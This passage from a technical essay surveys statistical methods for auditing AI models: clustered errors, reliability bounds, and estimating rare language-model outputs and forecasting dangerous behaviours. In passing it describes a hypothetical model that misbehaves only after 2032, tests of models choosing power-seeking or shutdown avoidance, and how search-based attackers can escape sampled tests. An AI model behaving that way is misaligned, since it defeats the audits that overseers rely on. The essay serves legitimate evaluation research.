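Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, a method from the social sciences. If SE₀ is the usual standard error, sᵢ the score on item i and s̄ the average score, then

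SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

The sum runs over every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster. If items in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows. If their results are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. Miller compared the clustered and unclustered errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Dividing the number of questions by the square of the ratio of clustered to unclustered error gives the number of independent questions that would be equally informative.

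| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ usual error | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (maths questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

The formula gives no useful error for a clean sample, because every score equals the average and the clustered error is zero too. The cautious approach is to count each cluster as one draw. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), a test of whether AI agents break EU law, has 600 requests built from 60 originals, and each request runs ten times. If an agent did nothing illegal in any of the 6,000 runs, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.05%. Counting only the 60 originals would give about 5%. The right bound depends on how similarly the agent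 treats variants of a request, which a clean result doesn't show.

With few clusters, even clustered standard errors are too small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate had the right coverage at every sample size.

Repeated runs of one prompt form a cluster too, so a new prompt usually adds more information than a repeat. Miller gives an example where the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and asking four times cuts it by half. Repeats can't cut it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. An auditor with probability access can get the full two-thirds reduction from one query per question if the answer is a single token. Lowering the temperature also makes repeats agree, but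 Miller advises against it because it changes the model under study. In a similar true/false example, setting the temperature to zero triples the part of the variance that repeats can't remove.

Failures can also come in runs, for instance when a vehicle's software keeps failing for several seconds. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses a model with a separate probability that an execution fails when the previous one did. If this probability is 90% and the overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, failures come in runs of about ten, with roughly 10,000 executions from the start of one run to the start of the next. A stretch of 3,000 consecutive executions would then have a 74% chance of containing no failures, whereas the rule of three assumes a 5% chance.

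### Wrong inputs, reused tests and changing models

A bound for one input distribution may not hold for another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another, so test cases have to be statistically representative of real use. If the test never includes a kind of query that makes up 1% of real use, every query of that kind could be a violation, and more of the same testing cannot bring the bound for real use below 1%.

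If the auditor knows that no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, they can conclude that the violation rate in use is at most c times the rate in the test. With c = 5, a bound of 0.1% on the test rate gives a bound of 0.5% on the rate in use. But c is large when a behaviour is rare in tests and common in use, and often nobody knows c.

A test set also loses its value once developers have tuned the model on it. If a model violates the property on 1% of inputs, a test with 3,000 prompts finds about 30 violations. Suppose the developers then train the model to handle only those 30 prompts. The same test now finds no violations, which suggests a rate below 0.1%, but the rate on new inputs is still about 1%. Choosing the best of many versions by their results on one test set also tends to understate the chosen version's rate. If the versions already exist when the auditor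 draws the test, the correction for many properties also applies here, with m as the number of versions. If developers change the model in response to the failures, the correction doesn't work and the auditor needs fresh prompts.

The bound applies only to the version the auditor tested, so it does not cover even a repaired version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test results used in a reliability claim to come from the same version of the system. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a bad fix could make a program worse by an unlimited amount, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the program for a long time without a failure.

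### Stratified sampling

Simple random sampling gives little information about small groups. If 1% of the questions put to an assistant concern medicine doses, a sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them. Even if all 30 answers are free of errors, the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate for this group is about 10%.

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the inputs into groups, or strata, and chooses how many to draw from each. If Wₕ is the share of real inputs in group h, rₕ the observed violation rate there and nₕ the number of draws, the overall estimate and its variance are

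r = Σₕ Wₕ rₕ

Var(r) ≈ Σₕ Wₕ² rₕ(1 − rₕ)/nₕ

Taking 500 of the 3,000 draws from dose questions reduces the bound for a clean result in that group to 0.6%.

The overall estimate also becomes more precise if violation rates differ a lot between groups and the auditor samples the risky group more heavily. Suppose the true rate is 5% for dose questions and 0.01% for everything else, or about 0.06% overall. A simple random sample of 3,000 has a standard error of 0.045 percentage points. Sampling 500 dose questions and 2,500 others reduces it to 0.022 points, which a simple random sample would need about 12,000 draws to match. Keeping each group's share the same as in real use gains almost nothing here, because the sample still has only 30 dose questions.

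Stratification doesn't improve the overall bound when the whole sample is clean. The auditor can't tell which group contains any undetected violations, so they have to assume it is the group that gives the highest bound. The bound is then 3 times the largest Wₕ/nₕ, and it can't fall below 3/n. For the 500 and 2,500 split it is 0.12%, slightly worse than the 0.1% from a simple sample. The method also needs correct shares Wₕ. If dose questions are really 3% of traffic, the overall estimate is too low by more than half.

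### Estimating what hasn't appeared yet

So far the auditor has known which property to check. They may also want to know how much of the model's behaviour they haven't seen at all. I. J. Good published an answer in 1953 that carries his name and Alan Turing's. Sort the sampled responses into kinds, and count the kinds that appear exactly once:

unseen probability ≈ (number of kinds seen once)/n

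If 400 kinds of response appear exactly once in 10,000 draws, the next draw has about a 4% chance of being a kind that hasn't appeared yet.

This works because each draw can be treated as if it came after the other 9,999. Its kind would then be new exactly when it appears only once in the full sample, which is true of 400 of the 10,000 draws. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) notes that the estimate's bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the bias is negligible here.

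The random error is larger. According to *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the unseen probability exceeds its average over all samples of size n by more than ε with probability at most exp(−ε²n). The number of kinds seen once also varies, but replacing one draw changes it by at most two, which limits its error in a similar way. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of failing, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the unseen probability is below about 8.6%.

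A kind with a probability of 0.1% would almost certainly have turned up in 10,000 draws, so if the unseen share really is 4%, it must be spread over at least 40 rarer kinds. The estimate doesn't identify those kinds or show whether any are harmful. For a property the auditor can already check, the rule of three gives a much stronger result, since 10,000 draws without the property bound its probability at 0.03%.

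The estimate also depends on how the auditor sorts responses. It is close to 100% if every distinct text counts as its own kind, because nearly all long responses appear only once, and zero if the kinds are "answers" and "refusals".

### Failure rates too low to test

Some systems need failure rates so low that random testing seems unable to verify them. US aviation rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

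Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how much testing such rates would require. Their example is a program that handles ten inputs per second and must have a probability of failure of at most 10⁻⁹ during a ten-hour flight. The program handles 360,000 inputs in that time, so the probability of failure per input has to be below 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running in parallel would take an average of 114 years to produce one. By the rule of three, demonstrating the rate would take about 10¹⁵ inputs without a failure, or 34 years of testing at a million inputs per second.

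Developers might instead test, repair each fault they find, and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an experimental program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear.

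They allow an exception for slow systems. If a program receives one input per month and a test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days. They warn that slow systems usually take longer to compute each answer, and that someone has to check the answers.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion from Bayesian statistics. For an observer with no prior opinion who has seen t₀ hours without a failure,

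P(no failure in the next t hours) = t₀/(t₀ + t)

An observer who has seen a thousand hours without a failure can therefore claim only an even chance that the next thousand will have none, and would need to have seen a billion such hours to claim the same chance for the next billion.

They also doubted that other evidence could fill the gap. If a developer's method has succeeded in all ten of its previous projects and we know nothing else, the probability that it succeeds again is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%, which is far too low. A mathematical proof helps, but it may contain errors, and the description of the program and its surroundings that it relies on may not match reality. Combining a good record with a long test without failures would raise confidence, but not dramatically.

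Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny having set the fixed limit that people later credited to them, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴. They say the limit depends on the system and on how much testing is feasible, and that faster computers have moved it. As more testing becomes feasible, doubts about the test equipment and the oracle matter more. If there is a 1% chance that the checker never registers a certain kind of violation, 10¹⁵ clean results do not reduce that 1%.

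### Adding evidence from before the test

Later researchers at the same London centre, with colleagues elsewhere, made the combination of evidence more precise. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a full prior distribution over failure rates, and with few or no failures the result depends heavily on the prior's shape. Their method needs much less from the assessor, who states a confidence θ that the rate is at most some low engineering target ε. It then finds the least favourable prior that fits this statement.

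For n clean draws and a claimed limit p above ε, the least favourable prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p. This gives

P(rate ≤ p, given n clean draws) ≥ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

The table shows how many clean draws bring the result to 95%, given a limit of 1 in 1,000 and an engineering target of 1 in 100,000.

| Prior confidence θ that the target is met | Clean draws needed |
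|---|---|
| 10% | 5,200 |
| 50% | 3,000 |
| 90% | 750 |
| 95% | 0 |

A sceptic therefore needs more tests than the rule of three requires, and someone who is 90% sure needs a quarter as many. This 95% is the probability that the claim is true, so it means something different from the 95% in the rule of three, as Zhao and colleagues stress.

The saving helps with moderate targets but doesn't make extreme ones practical to test. As long as ε is far below p, prior confidence of 90% cuts the testing by about a factor of four whatever p is, so the flight program would still need more than eight years at a million inputs per second. The test is short only if prior confidence is already very close to 95%, and then nearly all the support for the claim comes from the prior. Zhao and colleagues accept that some targets will remain too high to verify in practice, so on this point they are closer to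 the 1993 papers than "reply" might suggest.

The argument then depends on whether anyone can justify θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at how often similar systems, verified in similar ways, turned out to be free of dangerous faults. For self-driving cars, they point to simple safety subsystems that can stop the vehicle. These may not need machine learning, in which case ordinary verification works on them. An auditor of a customer-service assistant could similarly get strong prior confidence from a short program that deletes every email address except the company's own.

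What a sample shows also depends on how carefully people record failures. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. Their example is a log of 50,000 decisions with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. They show that if the log records only that four decisions were wrong, an assessor can make dangerously optimistic claims even when trying to treat the missing detail cautiously. Full records are hard to get because once the monitor has made the car brake, nobody can observe whether it would have crashed otherwise. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened, often by simulation. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that these reconstructed labels are correct.

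## Estimating predictions too rare to sample

A random sample of n runs usually misses an output whose probability is far below 1/n, so the observed rate is zero whether the true probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call distinguishing such probabilities "low-probability estimation". The auditor specifies an input distribution, a model and a yes/no property of the output, and can run the model far fewer times than it would take to see the property once.

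In their version of the problem, the model M reads a prompt x and outputs the token with the highest score. For a target token t, the auditor wants to know

Pr( M(x) = t ), with x drawn from the input distribution

Such rare outputs can still matter, because a deployed model may process many more inputs than any test, and a change in the inputs can make the output much more common, especially if someone is looking for prompts that trigger it. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this work, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that works out the date from its input and behaves normally until 2032. To make it misbehave, an auditor would have to forge convincing newspaper articles from 2032. It may be easier to randomise details such as the president's name, so that a tiny share of the articles are convincing, and then estimate how often the model would misbehave on that distribution.

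To test estimation methods against known answers, Wu and Hilton ran each of three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each of eight distributions. These distributions choose each token independently and include random English words and strings of hexadecimal digits. Wu and Hilton then picked up to 256 target tokens with observed frequencies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They gave each estimation method a budget of about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, so random sampling would on average produce less than one example of even the most common target.

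### Sampling where the output is common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q, under which the target output is more common, and corrects for the change by weighting each result. If p is the original distribution, then

Pr( M(x) = t ) = average, over x drawn from q, of [ p(x)/q(x) ] · 1[M(x) = t]

where the last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a prompt has three slots, that each independently contains a certain word with probability 1/1,000, and that the model outputs t exactly when all three contain it. The true probability of t is then one in a billion. The auditor instead samples prompts in which each slot contains the word half the time. One prompt in eight then triggers t, and each of these has a weight of (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹. The expected weighted average is 1/8 × 8 × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻⁹, which is correct, and with 800 runs its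 standard error is about 9% of the true value.

The hard part is finding a good q. Wu and Hilton tested two ways, both of which use the gradient of t's score to estimate how replacing a token would change that score. They therefore need weight access. The simpler method treats each position in the prompt separately and raises the probability of tokens that increase t's score on average. It can miss combinations, for example if t wins only when the last two tokens are the same. The other method scores whole prompts:

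q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp( score of t on x / T )

A lower T makes q favour high-scoring prompts more strongly. The program can't sample from q directly, so it takes a random walk through possible prompts, replacing one token at a time. Wu and Hilton adapted the replacement step from an algorithm for finding jailbreaks.

If the search finds no prompt that triggers the output, every term in the average is zero, so the estimate is zero too. This doesn't show that the output is especially rare. An auditor could apply the 3/n rule to the draws from q, but would have to multiply the result by the largest value of p/q. That value is never below 1, so a failed search gives no better upper limit than ordinary sampling with the same number of runs.

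A search can also find one trigger and miss another. Suppose the model in the example also outputs t when all three slots contain a second word, which is just as rare as the first. The true probability is then two in a billion. If q favours only the first word and keeps the others in their original proportions, 800 runs will nearly always give an estimate of about one in a billion. About once in ten million attempts, the sample will include the second trigger and the estimate will be about 1%. Importance sampling is unbiased because these rare overestimates balance the common underestimates on average, but a single estimate will almost always be about half the true value.

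Unbiasedness gives a lower limit on the true probability, though auditors usually need an upper limit. A quantity that can't be negative exceeds 20 times its average at most 5% of the time. An auditor who knows p/q exactly can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true probability is at least a twentieth of the estimate.

For some outputs, no feasible search will find an input that produces them. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a hash function that scrambles its input into 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a particular result would take far too long, so importance sampling would estimate the probability of that result as zero. But if we treat the bits as fair coin flips, we can easily estimate it as 2⁻²⁵⁶. This suggests looking for methods that don't need an example of the output.

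### Recombining internal activations

Just before its last step, a transformer has turned the prompt into a list of numbers, which in these models has 512 entries. A final multiplication converts these activations into a score for every token. Quadratic logit decomposition records the activations for n random prompts and splits each list into two parts, a and b, that add up to the original. It then combines every a with every b:

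estimate = (number of pairs i, j for which aᵢ + bⱼ gives t the highest score) / n²

With 65,536 prompts, this produces about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to expect about four hits for a one-in-a-billion output. The program can count the hits without checking every combination because part a always lies along a single direction. For each b, the values of a that produce t form one interval, so after sorting the a's, the program can quickly count how many fall inside it.

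The method reduces the number of runs most when both parts contribute equally to the output. Wu and Hilton calculate this for a simple case where a and b are single numbers that follow bell curves and the model outputs t when their weighted sum is large enough. For an output with a probability of 1 in 100 million, the method needs about 10,000 runs if a and b count equally and about 28,000 if b counts twice as much. If only a matters, it needs 100 million, the same as random sampling. To balance the parts, Wu and Hilton choose the direction of the smallest change from the average activations that would make the model output t. They measure this change after rescaling the activations to be uncorrelated and vary equally.

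The estimate is correct only if a and b are independent, and the rescaling guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. Suppose t wins when both parts are extreme, and each is extreme for 1 prompt in 10,000. Recombining them gives an estimate of 1 in 100 million. But if b is extreme for 1% of the prompts that make a extreme, the true probability is 1 in a million. The 65,536 recorded prompts would probably include none where both are extreme. The correlation would hardly reveal the link either, because it depends mostly on ordinary prompts.

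More runs don't solve this problem. When Wu and Hilton gave the method a much larger sample, its accuracy improved at first, then levelled off below that of importance sampling.

### Scoring estimates of tiny probabilities

Comparing these methods requires a measure of error, and the usual squared difference is useless here. If the true probability is 1 in 100,000, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and Hilton instead use the Itakura–Saito loss, which depends on the ratio r of the true probability to the estimate:

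loss = r − ln r − 1

An exact estimate has r = 1 and a loss of 0. An estimate ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so Wu and Hilton first replaced each method's estimate x with ax^c + b. They chose a, b and c to minimise the loss on tokens with known probabilities, and scored each token using values fitted to the other tokens.

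The table shows the average losses. The "Gaussian fit" method fits a bell curve to the gap between t's score and the highest score, and the constant is the single guess with the lowest loss.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
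| Gaussian fit | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling gave the lowest loss on all three models. The version that treats positions separately did best on the one-layer model, and the random walk did best on the two larger ones. Wu and Hilton think this is because combinations of tokens matter more in larger models. Even so, a loss of 1.48 is what a method would get if every estimate were about eleven times too high. The actual errors varied a lot between tokens and input distributions. The adjustment also makes the methods look better than they would in an audit, because it replaces estimates of zero with a small positive number chosen using the true probabilities, which an auditor wouldn't know.

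### Reaching a rare output in steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very rare event into a series of more common ones. Let s be t's score minus the highest score of any other token, so that the model outputs t when s is above 0. For rising thresholds L₁, L₂ and so on, up to a final threshold of 0,

Pr( s ≥ 0 ) = Pr( s ≥ L₁ ) × Pr( s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁ ) × … × Pr( s ≥ 0 given s ≥ the threshold before )

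Suppose an auditor starts with 2,000 random inputs, called particles. The auditor sets the first threshold so that the top tenth (200 particles) pass it, and discards the rest. They copy the survivors to get back to 2,000, then change each copy at random many times, undoing any change that takes it below the threshold. This gives 2,000 varied particles above the first threshold. The auditor sets the second threshold so that a tenth of these pass, and so on. If the auditor reaches s = 0 at the seventh threshold, the estimate is (1/10)⁷, or 1 in 10 million, from a population of only 2,000 particles.

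The changes have to be small, or most of them would take the particle below the threshold. Small changes are easy to make to images, and Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019. They are harder to make to text, where replacing one word can have a large effect. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore change the activations instead of the prompt. They fit a probability distribution to the activations from 65,536 random prompts and use its gradient to keep the particles close to typical activations, while the rising thresholds push them towards t.

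Their version uses 2,000 particles and keeps about 40% of them at each threshold, so reaching a probability of 1 in 10 million takes about 18 thresholds. At each threshold, the program proposes 900 changes to every particle. Each change requires recomputing only the last step of the model, but an estimate still takes three to seven times as long as importance sampling and 300 to 400 times as long as quadratic logit decomposition.

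The result is a probability under the fitted distribution, and that distribution may be wrong for the extreme activations that matter most. Some of those activations may not correspond to any possible prompt. Parulekar and Liu use a distribution with heavier tails than a bell curve, which makes extreme values more likely. They tested this choice on 12 target tokens for strings of hexadecimal digits. With a bell curve, 11 of the 12 estimates were at least 1,000 times too low. Their usual distribution produced one estimate that low, and a distribution with still heavier tails produced none.

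Repeating the procedure doesn't reveal such errors. When Parulekar and Liu ran it five times per token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the total variance in error (measured on a log scale). An auditor could therefore get nearly the same answer five times even if the true probability is 1,000 times higher.

### How the ranking depends on the penalty

Parulekar and Liu tested their method on Wu and Hilton's models and input distributions, again with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They didn't adjust the estimates first, so they needed a loss that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For each target, they compute

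loss = ∫ (t − truth) · (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from the true probability to the estimate

Here t is any probability between the two, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the loss finite. At α = 1.5, the loss is about the same for an estimate ten times too high and one ten times too low. Higher values of α penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and α = 2 with ε = 0 gives the Itakura–Saito loss. The average weights each target so that the same relative error counts about equally for common and rare tokens.

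| Method | α = 1.5: 1, 2 and 4 layers | α = 2: 1, 2 and 4 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting in activation space | 17, 51, 28 | 670, 20,500, 4,550 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 67, 54, 47 | 8, 2,020, 857 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225, 443, 707 | 83,800, 338,000, 538,000 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456, 453, 380 | 312,000, 285,000, 279,000 |

With balanced penalties, splitting performs best on the one-layer and four-layer models and is nearly tied on the two-layer model. With heavier penalties for underestimates, quadratic logit decomposition performs best on all three because it tends to overestimate.

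The choice of loss can change which estimation method scores better. Suppose method A makes every estimate ten times too high, while method B is exactly right for three-quarters of tokens and ten times too low for the rest. If the loss is the square of the error in powers of ten, A scores 1 and B scores 0.25, so B is better. With the Itakura–Saito loss, A scores 1.40 and B scores 1.67, so A is better. Both rankings are valid: the first loss penalises overestimates and underestimates equally, while the second penalises underestimates more. Missing a catastrophic output is usually worse than investigating a false alarm, which favours A. But an auditor who has to decide which of 1,000 possible failures to investigate first may prefer B.

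The importance sampling methods did best in 2024 but come last here, largely because their estimates of zero are now scored as zero. Their exact scores mean little because they depend on the choice of ε. At the value used for α = 2, the penalty for estimating zero is about 3,000 points if the true probability is 1 in a billion and about 30 million if it is 1 in 100,000. A few failed searches for the more common targets can therefore dominate the average.

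Quadratic logit decomposition can also underestimate probabilities, so it isn't a safe upper limit. With α = 2, an estimate a billion times too high has a loss of only about 20. On strings of hexadecimal digits, the method's average loss for the two-layer model was about 14,600, so some of its estimates must have been far too low.

The "true" probabilities are uncertain too. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured frequency has a standard error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the targets with the fewest appearances, splitting no longer consistently beat quadratic logit decomposition under the balanced penalty. Splitting's advantage was mostly on the rarer targets. For tokens more common than about 1 in 2 million, quadratic logit decomposition did better on the two-layer and four-layer models.

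Importance sampling can give a lower limit on the probability, but none of these methods gives a sound upper bound, or a better upper limit than ordinary sampling. Parulekar and Liu recommend treating their estimates as diagnostic evidence to combine with other tests. The evidence for the methods also comes only from transformers with at most four layers, which were small enough for researchers to run billions of times to find the true probabilities. The prompts were strings of independently chosen tokens, and the output was always a single token, which a developer could block. Parulekar and Liu describe a 2026 method by Angell and colleagues that handles whole responses to a fixed prompt. It samples from a version of the model steered towards unsafe responses, then reweights the samples as in importance sampling. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since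 turned to even simpler networks and tries to estimate their outputs from the weights without running them.

### Forecasting the worst of many queries

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a different approach on much larger models. They give each query an elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows a certain behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will usually look harmless when tested with one response, but its elicitation probability still shows how close it comes to producing the behaviour. An auditor who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate this directly if the behaviour is a specific text. Otherwise, they have to sample many responses to each query.

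The aim is to predict the highest elicitation probability among, say, 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000. For a query with elicitation probability P, Jones and colleagues define the score

ψ = −ln(−ln P)

They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores in the test:

ln( share of queries with a score above ψ ) = aψ + b

The slope a is negative because higher scores are rarer. The forecast for the worst of n queries comes from extending the line to the score that a fraction 1/n of queries should exceed.

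Suppose that in a test, 1 query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸ and 1 in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁶. Making the queries ten times rarer shrinks the exponent by a quarter, from 8 to 6. If the line stays straight, the exponent shrinks by another quarter each time, to 4.5 for 1 query in 10,000 and about 3.4 for 1 in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should have an elicitation probability of about 1 in 2,400, even though no query in the test had a probability above about 1 in a million.

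The straight line is an assumption about the tail. According to extreme value theory, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three general patterns under fairly broad conditions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the share of queries above a score eventually falls exponentially. But the top ten scores in a small test may not be far enough into the tail for the exponential pattern to hold. When Jones and colleagues estimated elicitation probabilities by sampling responses, many, but not all, of the tails looked straight.

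Their main tests used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries per substance and measured the probability of a specific harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both models. Using 100 to 1,000 of the queries, they forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and were too low 34% of the time. When they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, the forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

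The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Since 72% of forecasts were off by less than one power of ten, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method is therefore often useful but sometimes badly wrong, and it provides no way to tell which forecasts to distrust. Jones and colleagues suggest adding uncertainty estimates in future work.

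The worst single query isn't the only risk. If n queries have elicitation probabilities P₁, …, Pₙ and each gets one response, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is

1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₙ)

If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a rare output, the chance that at least one does is over 99.99%, although every query looks safe individually. Forecasts of this overall risk from 1,000 queries were off by an average of 1.3 powers of ten, compared with 2.5 for forecasts that used a bell curve.

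The probability of one specific harmful sentence also leaves out other wordings the model could use to give the same instructions. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each query and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere in the text. The forecast probabilities were off by an average of 0.17. They also tested whether system prompts would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose multiple-choice answers such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The average error was 0.05, but it rose to 0.14 when no prompt in the test had pushed the probability above one half, which is when a developer would most need a forecast.

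All of these forecasts assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. People who adapt their prompts to get around a model's defences would break this assumption. Even with a fixed distribution, a small test can miss a separate group of dangerous queries. If 1 query in 50,000 contains a phrase that always triggers the behaviour, a test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of including no such query. The ten highest scores would then come from ordinary queries, and a line through them would not reflect the phrase's effect.

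Jones and colleagues forecast at most three powers of ten beyond the size of their tests, because they had to run the larger set of queries to check each forecast. They expect the method to extend to deployments with billions of queries. Forecasting that far from a test of 1,000 queries would mean extrapolating by at least six powers of ten, twice as far as they have checked.

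## Bounding many predictions at once from the weights

An auditor with access to the weights can try to work out how the network computes its answers and use that to bound all its predictions at once, instead of extrapolating from a sample of queries. The verifiers' proofs about image classifiers also used the weights, but each proof covered only a small box of inputs around one image. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved bounds that cover a whole input domain.

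Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences, all equally likely. Each model has a single attention layer and no ReLU units, and on average the models got 99.92% of sequences right. The goal is to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy.

### Between a full list and an empty claim

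The most direct way to prove the model's accuracy is to run it on every sequence. This gives the exact accuracy, but Gross and colleagues estimate that it takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) arithmetic operations. An auditor can claim without any computation that the accuracy is between 0% and 100%, but that is true of every model, so it is useless. Gross and colleagues looked for proofs between these extremes. Their 102 strategies are the full check, a much shorter proof that groups the sequences, and 100 variants of a still shorter one.

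Each strategy combines a calculation on the model's weights with a mathematical argument that the result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. A computer runs the calculation on each model. The argument is the same for every model, so a proof's length is measured by the number of operations in the calculation. The table shows averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees |
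|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Groups defined by three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Two numbers at a time | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Two at a time, with cruder bounds on attention and on the last number's direct effect | 2²¹ | 28.3% |

The first step down the table cuts the operations by a factor of about four million but lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. After that, the bound falls quickly, while the reductions in operations are much smaller.

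### How one proof groups the sequences

To find useful groups, Gross and colleagues first had to work out how the models pick the largest number. From the last position, the model attends to each number in the sequence, with attention growing by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one in the number. It then copies the numbers into its output scores in proportion to their attention. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The hardest sequences have several numbers just below the largest. In 42, 41, 41, 41, for example, 42 gets only 3.4/(3.4 + 3), or 53%, of the attention.

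Now take the sequence 17, 42, 8, 23. The model gets it wrong only if some rival number scores at least as high as 42. Attention is a weighted average, so after multiplying by a positive constant, the rival's lead over 42 is a sum with one term for each number in the sequence. Suppose that for one rival the terms are

−10 (from 42) + 0.5 (from 23) + 2 (from 17) + 1 (from 8) = −6.5

The sum is negative, so 42 wins. If we replace the 8 with a second 17, the sum rises to −5.5, and 42 still wins. For any rival, at least one of two swaps, the 8 for a 17 or the 17 for an 8, must give a sum at least as high as the original. So if the model is right on both 17, 42, 17, 23 and 8, 42, 8, 23, it must also be right on 17, 42, 8, 23. The last number must stay the same because all the terms depend on it.

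So the proof only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 180,000 of these if order is ignored, or 1% of the domain. The calculation can safely ignore order because it assumes the worst effect that position could have. It also stores intermediate results, so each case takes little more than a softmax over four scores.

The advantage grows with the length of the sequence. With 20 numbers instead of four, the domain has about 10³⁶ sequences. The computation needed for the grouped proof grows in proportion to v³k², where v is the number of possible values and k is the length of the sequence, and 64³ × 20² is only about 10⁸.

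### Where the accuracy goes

The grouped proof guarantees an average accuracy of 95.31%, while the true average is 99.92%. If the model fails on 17, 42, 17, 23, the calculation also counts 17, 42, 8, 23 as wrong, although the model may get it right. The calculation also assumes the worst order, which makes it reject some correct answers. On average, the proof leaves about 790,000 sequences uncovered, while the models get about 13,000 wrong.

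The proofs that consider only two numbers at a time lose much more. They split the model's margin into parts, bound each part separately and add the bounds. Suppose that the margin is f(x, y) + g(y, z), where y is 0 or 1:

| | f | g | Lowest possible sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | 0 | −1 to 1 | −1 |
| y = 1 | 10 | −11 to −9 | −1 |

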